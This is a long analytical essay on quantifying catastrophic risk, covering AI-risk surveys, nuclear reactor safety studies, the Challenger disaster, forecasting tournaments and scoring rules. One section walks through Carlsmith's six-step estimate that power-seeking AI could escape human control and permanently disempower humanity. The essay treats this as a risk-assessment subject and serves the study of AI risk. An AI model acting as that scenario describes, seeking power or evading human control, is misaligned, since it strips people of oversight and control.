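Much of this work looks like Porter's mechanical objectivity. AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance and compared the people who replied with those who did not. Anyone with the raw answers can recalculate a median. The group asked two of its extinction questions again a year later, with a larger and broader sample, and got the same medians of 5% and 10%. Resolution criteria can be just as strict. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count because the company had already released both models.

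These rules cover how a survey asks its questions and combines the answers, but each respondent decides how to arrive at a probability. The Army Corps's manual, by contrast, also told clerks how to convert tons of freight into dollars of benefit. A survey respondent may build a detailed argument or write down the first small number that occurs to her, and both answers count equally towards the median. The procedure can be repeatable even though the respondents' judgements are not. There is also no authority that requires different surveys to use the same event, deadline or format, whereas the Bureau of the Budget tried to make rival agencies calculate benefits in the same way.

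The reasons for asking are mixed too. Grace's *FAQ* answers named criticisms, including the suspicion that AI Impacts slants its results to please funders. Here rules protect a distrusted group, as Porter would expect. But AI Impacts also argues that its survey disproves the common claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. That is closer to Deringer's picture of numbers as weapons in an argument. A rough number is enough for this purpose, because the claim is false whether the true median is 3% or 8%.

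Karger argues for asking because politicians already act on unstated beliefs about these risks, and a stated number gives other people something to dispute. He compared it to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. He advised anyone using the tournament's results to try a calculation with both 0.3% and 3%, and to be less confident in the decision if it changes. Outsiders such as titotal could correct the institute only because it published its procedure as well as a percentage. They still cannot check why a respondent wrote 3% and not 0.3%, because she had no rule for turning what she knows about AI into a number.

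## Calculating the probability from a chain of steps

An analyst can split a catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply them, instead of asking people outright how likely the catastrophe is. Every probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose a burglar has a 10% chance of getting over a garden wall, and a burglar who gets over it has a 50% chance of finding the back door unlocked. The chance of a burglary by this route is then 5%. Anyone can check the multiplication, but people can still dispute the two inputs or point out that the calculation leaves out other routes, such as a window.

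Engineers tried this method on nuclear reactors long before anyone tried it on AI. In 1953 General Electric's director of statistics at Hanford, the American plutonium works, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and combining their probabilities. Eight months later, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), the company realised it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, its engineers knew too little statistics, and its statisticians knew too little about reactors.

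### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. He had faster computers, more operating records and better diagrams. The work took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. By then Congress had replaced the AEC as regulator with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

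Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure inside the plant, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. If the emergency cooling fails too, the path ends in a melted core. A fault tree traces one system's failure back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. With records of how often such parts fail, engineers can estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it never has.

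Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and the emergency cooling has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts this way once in 10 million years. But suppose one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire. Then both fail about 1 time in 1,000, and the core is roughly ten times as likely to melt this way. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures, and they are easy to underestimate because each part looks reliable by itself.

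The team added up the probabilities of all the paths and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. With the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the United States would be 1 in 200 a year. The team then estimated deaths for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population, and concluded that the most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody.

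The executive summary set the result beside ordinary dangers.

| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fires and hot substances | 1 in 25,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

Readers also learned that a reactor accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor doing so. These comparisons mixed counted deaths, such as those from cars and lightning, with estimates. The reactor risk in the last row came entirely from the model, because no American commercial reactor had ever released a significant amount of radiation. The graphs comparing reactors with other disasters also included only deaths soon after an accident. A very severe accident, with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over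 the following few decades.

### A number for a distrusted agency

The AEC had good reason to want such a comparison. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes the background in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). In 1957 government scientists had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. Experts polled by the AEC thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but the agency had no calculation to support that view. A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One contractor's figures implied up to two major accidents a year once the country had 1,000 reactors. A rival estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff considered both accident rates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

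By the early 1970s the AEC had many challengers. A senator asked for the unpublished update, and a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for it. A federal court ruled against the agency over its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency asked why those reviews left out the worst accidents. The AEC's general manager hoped that Rasmussen would "bury" the 1957 study. James Ramey, a commissioner, pushed for the comparisons with everyday risks but was nervous about counting deaths at all, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

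This is much closer to Porter's Army Corps of Engineers than a survey of AI researchers is, because the agency faced identifiable challengers and answered them by bringing in an outsider to calculate the risk. But the calculation gave its sponsors only part of what they wanted. They approved the work in May 1973 after Rasmussen gave them a rough figure of one in a million for a serious accident. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 17,000 a year, though it still predicted that few people would die. It also traced much of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than to the spectacular accidents that regulators had concentrated on.

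If the study was meant to win trust, it failed. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, before the final version appeared, and Wellock writes that public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the decade.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked both the study's contents and the way Rasmussen's team had handled comments on the draft. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, it appointed seven reviewers in July 1977, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the execution poor. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. The team had handled common-cause failures badly, which could make reactors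 look too safe, but it had also ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which could make reactors look too dangerous. The reviewers were certain only that the uncertainty was larger than the factor of five either way given in the study's summary.

They also found the report "inscrutable", and even specialists struggled to follow a calculation from beginning to end. This was a serious failing because the number was meant to replace personal trust, and outsiders who cannot follow a calculation have to trust whoever did it. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had already shown.

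Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes, unlike some critics, that the study most likely overstated the risk, by a factor of 12. It agrees with the reviewers that the study understated the uncertainty, and estimates that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

The NRC accepted the review on 18 January 1979. Its policy statement, which the agency's lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to an appeal board in a Kansas licensing case, withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commissioners no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable but supported wider use of the method. This distinction was hard to convey. Science News ran the blunter headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), while the NRC told one correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for the study.

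New instructions to the staff, *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), allowed them to use the study's numbers to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to make its probabilities the main basis of a decision. Comparisons deserve more trust than the probabilities themselves. If an analyst underestimates a valve's failure rate by a factor of ten, and two designs depend on that valve equally, both results are wrong but the ranking may well be right. Although the study's probabilities were prominent in public argument, they had played little part in decisions inside the agency. When the staff searched for past uses of the study, they found only three that needed reconsideration.

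On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. According to the summary, plants had accumulated about 200 reactor-years of operation by 1975 and some 50 were running, so the total by the time of the accident was probably around 400. If meltdowns happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in 400 was about 2%. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but this one makes the estimate look optimistic.

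The study was much better at identifying where the danger lay. The accident combined a small leak with human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had called important. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of the study's method, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment.

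The method is still in use. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) treats it as a complement to older safety rules, which require plants to withstand a set list of failures. The commissioners found that plant operators' risk studies varied too much to be a complete basis for decisions, and asked the industry to standardise its methods and assumptions. Twenty years after Rasmussen, the method was still some way short of mechanical objectivity. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* criticises risk studies for assuming that plants always obey safety requirements, when inspections and reports reveal more than a thousand violations a year. Coyne (2024) describes the NRC's continuing work on the data and tools.

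Members of the public had little use for the figure of 1 in 5 billion, even though Porter called numbers a technology of distance. The method was more useful among colleagues. Engineers could use the trees to find out which valve to worry about, and they knew enough about the inputs to tell when to ignore the answer.

### The space shuttle

NASA had begun using fault trees in the 1960s. Bartel writes that it backed away from them at about the time the nuclear industry adopted them, because the numbers they produced were so uncertain. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, asked engineers, and they put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*,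 retells the episode as a warning about how institutions treat unwelcome expertise.

At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could launch a shuttle every day and expect to lose one about every 270 years. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

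The managers' falsely precise figure of 1 in 100,000 did not come from an error in a long calculation. They may have been quoting a target rather than a forecast. That would make the number less foolish but just as dangerous, because people can easily mistake an official target for an estimate. The engineers' figure was also a rough judgement, but it was far more accurate because it came from people who knew the hardware and were prepared to state an uncomfortable number.

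### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates how likely it is that, by 2070, people will lose control of advanced AI systems and those systems will permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects, which need not involve any deaths, so his result measures something different from the Forecasting Research Institute's criterion of 10% of people killed.

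The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
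| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for similar disasters that skip one of the steps.

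Carlsmith had no equivalent of the pump records for these steps. His 65% for the first comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. He gives the second a 20% chance of failing because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work. He found the third harder to estimate. He expected that a system that never seeks power under any circumstances would be very hard to build, but he was much less sure about one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. He also expected testing to catch many problems. The fourth step could fail because smaller accidents give people time to react. The fifth could fail because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He admits that he had not thought very much about the sixth.

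Carlsmith uses numbers because he thinks they communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to disagree productively. The table supports this. A sceptic who accepts everything except the fifth step, and gives that 4% instead of 40%, gets 0.5%. Someone who regards the first two steps as settled by recent progress, and changes nothing else, gets 9.9%. By comparing their estimates for each step, these two people can find where they disagree, which they couldn't do from the final figures alone.

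Porter's explanation does not fit Carlsmith well, because he volunteered his figures without pressure from a hostile committee. He is also franker about their weaknesses than an agency defending itself would probably be. He writes that he and his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for worrying about AI. He also suspects that such specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

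### How far the answer moves

Small changes to the inputs make a large difference to the result. Raising each of the six probabilities by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 12.7%, nearly eight times the roughly 1.6% that results from lowering each by ten points. Yet few people could confidently explain why a step deserves 65% and not 55%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

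In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Ten-point changes to the probabilities of the steps could easily produce that increase. But the note gives no new values for the six steps, so readers cannot tell which ones he had revised and, as with a survey answer, have only the final figure.

Splitting the argument into more steps tends to produce a smaller number, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 26% with six steps and 7% with twelve, even if the extra steps add nothing new. Each estimate must also assume that the earlier steps have come true, which is hard to imagine properly. For the fourth step, one has to picture a world where people already have strong reasons to build dangerous systems and safe ones are much harder to make. Anyone who pictures today's world instead will probably choose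 too low a figure.

Carlsmith knew of these problems and tried shorter versions of the argument. One has three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and gives 4.6%. This supports his six-step estimate less than it seems to, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept his probabilities consistent. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups of people who had seen neither. Using fewer steps can also cause errors, because a person who forecasts the disaster directly can overlook how many things have to happen first.

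The spread may not matter for some purposes. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. Both 1.6% and 12.7% are more than 100,000 times higher. He answers the complaint that such probabilities are not objective by noting that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested ones. This is a fair defence of using rough numbers, but it works only if the true figure is somewhere near the range. The comparison with aviation will not persuade someone who thinks the whole scenario is misconceived.

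### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. X can happen together with A or together with not-A, but not both, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

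P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each case gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A published risk estimate supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, so we allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, we still think a catastrophe very unlikely, say 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 times 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the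 possibility that the argument is flawed.

Mistakes are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. They treat an argument as sound if its background theory is adequate, the model built from that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If we give these conditions probabilities of 99%, 95% and 99%, the whole argument has about a 93% chance of being sound. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a simple mistake, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

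The reactor industry provides an extreme example. Around 1970, regulators worried that a reactor might fail to shut down when needed. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds below 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. An AEC adviser called the company's figure "nonsense". Even without finding the error, one could see the problem by applying the same two allowances of 1 in 1,000, which raise the company's estimate to one in a million, about 400 million times higher. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

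Doubts about an argument are as likely to lower a moderate probability as to raise it, and correcting Carlsmith's 5% estimate could move it either way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his six steps are a bad guide. If the risk in that case is 1%, his estimate falls to 4.2%. If the risk is 20%, it rises to 8%. But when the original estimate is close to zero, almost any allowance for error raises it, because there is hardly any room below it.

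The correction requires a value for P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. Nobody has good data for this, so the analyst has to supply another judgement. Ord and colleagues reply that even crude values are enough to show when an estimate is too small to believe. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also helps, because both would have to fail before the conclusion lost their support.

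Their formula therefore undermines very low estimates of AI risk more than it undermines Carlsmith's. The college graduates who answered in odds gave a median estimate of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Someone who gives that estimate, but accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that her reasoning is flawed and a 1% risk of extinction if it is, should raise her estimate to about 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times as high. She can avoid this only if she is more confident in her reasoning or has a separate reason to think the risk is tiny even if that reasoning is flawed.

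## Whether a forecast of catastrophe can be checked

A forecaster who cannot explain her number may still persuade people to use it if her earlier forecasts were accurate. This differs from the cases Porter described, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to show how it reached its ratio of benefits to costs. A forecaster with a track record has full discretion over how she reaches a probability, because the fixed rule applies only afterwards, when somebody grades her. Anyone who applies that rule to the same forecasts and outcomes will calculate the same grade.

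### How forecasters earn a record

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. As Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. Many experts also made predictions too vague to be proved wrong. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Harford says Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait.

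After the deadline, a scoring rule converts the forecast into a grade. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. For example, one forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and another might give 90%.

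| | Says 70% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it rains | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Brier score if it stays dry | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Log score if it rains | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Log score if it stays dry | −1.20 | −2.30 |

The bolder forecaster does better if it rains and much worse if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, then over many such days the first forecaster's Brier score averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while the second's averages 0.25. Their log scores average −0.61 and −0.76. Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

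A single day's results are weak evidence of forecasting skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. The project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, needed nine months to collect enough answers.

### No comparable cases and no tested theory

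The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of this helps with forecasts of human extinction caused by AI. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or her own forecasting record, and that all three fail for this kind of forecast.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. No class is uniquely correct, since the insurer could group drivers by city, by age or by both. But Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can accept. Tetlock has defended using the method for events that look unique. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but a forecaster could compare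 the case with other failed negotiations, other withdrawals from international agreements or other forced changes of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, and say that AI differs from it in degree. People have proposed several reference classes for AI extinction, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They think none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The estimate would also depend largely on the class chosen, because most species that ever lived have died out but no industrial revolution has exterminated humanity.

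A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory connects the small failures of today's AI systems to the end of humanity. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids, and the estimates do not address loss of control. Carlsmith's six steps were not based on a tested theory either.

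Readers can still check the forecaster's record, but skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe her. Sempere (2023), a forecaster, begins a list of difficulties in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* with the "imperfect fit" between excellent forecasters and long-term questions. An AI catastrophe would depend on both technology and society, and skill at predicting one may not carry over to the other. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not.

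### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Scoring rules also penalize forecasters only slightly for exaggerating rare risks. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, her log score is about −0.01, compared with −0.0001 if she had given the true chance. She would lose more by forecasting a 69% chance of rain instead of 70% on a day when it rains.

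Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probabilities of a large set of events, spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true figure is lower. They estimate that we would have to grade on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F comes out ahead. They conclude that systematic overestimation of such low-probability risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

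These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. One may then get easier questions or have better luck, and this noise hides G's small errors. But tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, so F and G get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and the noise from those events cancels out.

To see how much this helps, call the floor ε (here 0.01) and the true probability p. The number of questions needed is roughly

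N ≈ 1.645² × variance / mean²

where the mean and variance are those of F's lead over G on one question, and a normally distributed quantity stays less than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 95% of the time. With the log score, when p is below ε, F gains about ε − p if the event does not happen and loses ln(ε/p) if it does. F's average lead at that p is therefore about ε − p − p ln(ε/p). Integrating from 0 to ε gives a mean of ε²/4, and the same procedure for the squared lead gives a variance of about ε²/4. With the Brier score the mean is ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3. So

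Log score: N ≈ 2.71 × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

Brier score: N ≈ 2.71 × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

If the two forecasters answered separate sets of questions, meeting the same 95% standard would take about two billion forecasts with the log score and two trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's round numbers are therefore, if anything, too low for their set-up, but asking both forecasters the same questions makes the task many thousands of times easier.

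Most of the 100,000 questions are wasted, because F and G agree on 99% of them. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions are enough with the log score and about 800 with the Brier score. G gives each of the 1,100 events a 1% chance, so about eleven should happen, but only five or six do. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, and an exact calculation gives a somewhat higher number of the same order of magnitude.

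Larger errors take fewer events to detect. If G assigns a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%.

So people who exaggerate rare risks can be caught, given enough rare events. In practice this would take more questions than the formula implies, because no real forecaster knows the true probabilities and the questions may not be independent. For example, one financial crisis could decide most of a thousand questions about bank failures.

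The correction does not help with an event that can happen only once. Even if a forecaster judged the risk of dam failures and bank collapses very well, we would still have to guess whether that skill extends to AI. If the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction by 2100 were right, there would be only a 5% chance that a hundred comparable cases all ended safely, so a hundred safe outcomes would cast serious doubt on the estimate. We have only one case, and if it ends in extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about scoring rules is too strong, but their point about missing cases doesn't depend on it.

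They also object that the log score gives an infinite penalty, which later forecasts can't offset, to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster will play safe by choosing the high end of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million. Her expected score is best if she states the average, about 0.5%, although the midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1 in 10,000.

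But 0.5% is not an exaggeration. If her beliefs are reasonable, disasters of this kind will happen about 0.5% of the time, and that is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention. It misleads only readers who infer from it that she has evidence for a risk of that size.

### What the first resolved questions showed

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

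According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters did no better than either of two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the formula that extends the trend.

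Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
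|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we multiply the four probabilities in each column, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the evidence for trusting the experts on AI, because it treats the four outcomes as independent. Faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Reactor engineers had the same common-cause problem with their pumps. The questions also covered only how capable AI would become, while the dispute about extinction is partly about what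 very capable AI would do.

Later evidence points the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and machine forecasters saw a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one that year. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone using the tournament's numbers should prefer the forecasting specialists' estimates because such specialists had outperformed subject experts in the past, but that advice has turned out to be poor for forecasts of AI progress.

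The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. This is a weak test, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and a noisy measure can hide a real connection. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

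Analysts sometimes need a number before the forecasts can be checked. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics, and treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological risk. He calculates that the experts' figure for the annual risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figure, one version of his model implies that faster science does more harm than good if we value the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, this holds only if we place an enormous value on the long-run future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the scores published a year later gave little reason to prefer either group.

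### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method the tournament used to reward long-range forecasts. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two independent teams, and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the others to work hard at finding the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

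People can also agree on a wrong answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match. They could settle on any of these answers, because once they all give the same one, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Karger and his co-authors rule out the answers that take less work by assuming that at least one person always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption looks doubtful for AI, because the tournament's two groups argued for months and their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

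The paper also considers people who adjust their answers to match a bias they expect in others, ignore private information, do too little work or collude with a friend on the other team. Large teams reduce the problem of ignored private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anonymity makes collusion harder.

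The experiment with members of the public supported the method, although on a second measure, which also graded the high and low ends of each person's range, people paid to match superforecasters did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy. But the questions were about things like the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead, where an hour of research can improve anyone's forecast. In another study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how various policies would change American deaths from COVID-19, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations look good in hindsight.

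Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results but argue that the method doesn't solve the problem of missing cases or of very rare events. They also point out that the tournament's medians are now public. Future participants can start from them, make small adjustments and collect their rewards, so estimates could converge without anyone learning anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were better at predicting their peers' forecasts gave lower estimates of existential risk. This could mean that careful people worry less, or only that people with ordinary opinions find it easier to guess what others think. The less worried participants did not later score better for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict one another, resembles the trust among Porter's physicists, who relied on their sense of which colleagues were reliable,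 but it uses a formula instead. The members' ability to predict one another gives an outsider who distrusts the whole panel no reason to trust it.

### What forecasters reply

Forecasters argue, with good reason, that governments should not ignore such numbers, because nobody can act without some estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also work well if the danger turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that is an argument about political legitimacy and does not make their own forecast easier to check.

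Forecasters have also handled some events that seemed unique well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. But the forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from, and the question's deadline was only a year away.

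A more promising reply is to forecast smaller things that people can observe. Harford thinks limited losses of money or life might tell us something about larger risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where a good record would count as evidence. However, it is hard to infer large risks from small events. The same physics governs small and large asteroid impacts, but a payment system crash caused by an AI's coding error may tell us nothing about whether a much more capable AI would try to escape human control. A decade without serious accidents would not rule that out either.

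### Forecasts by machine

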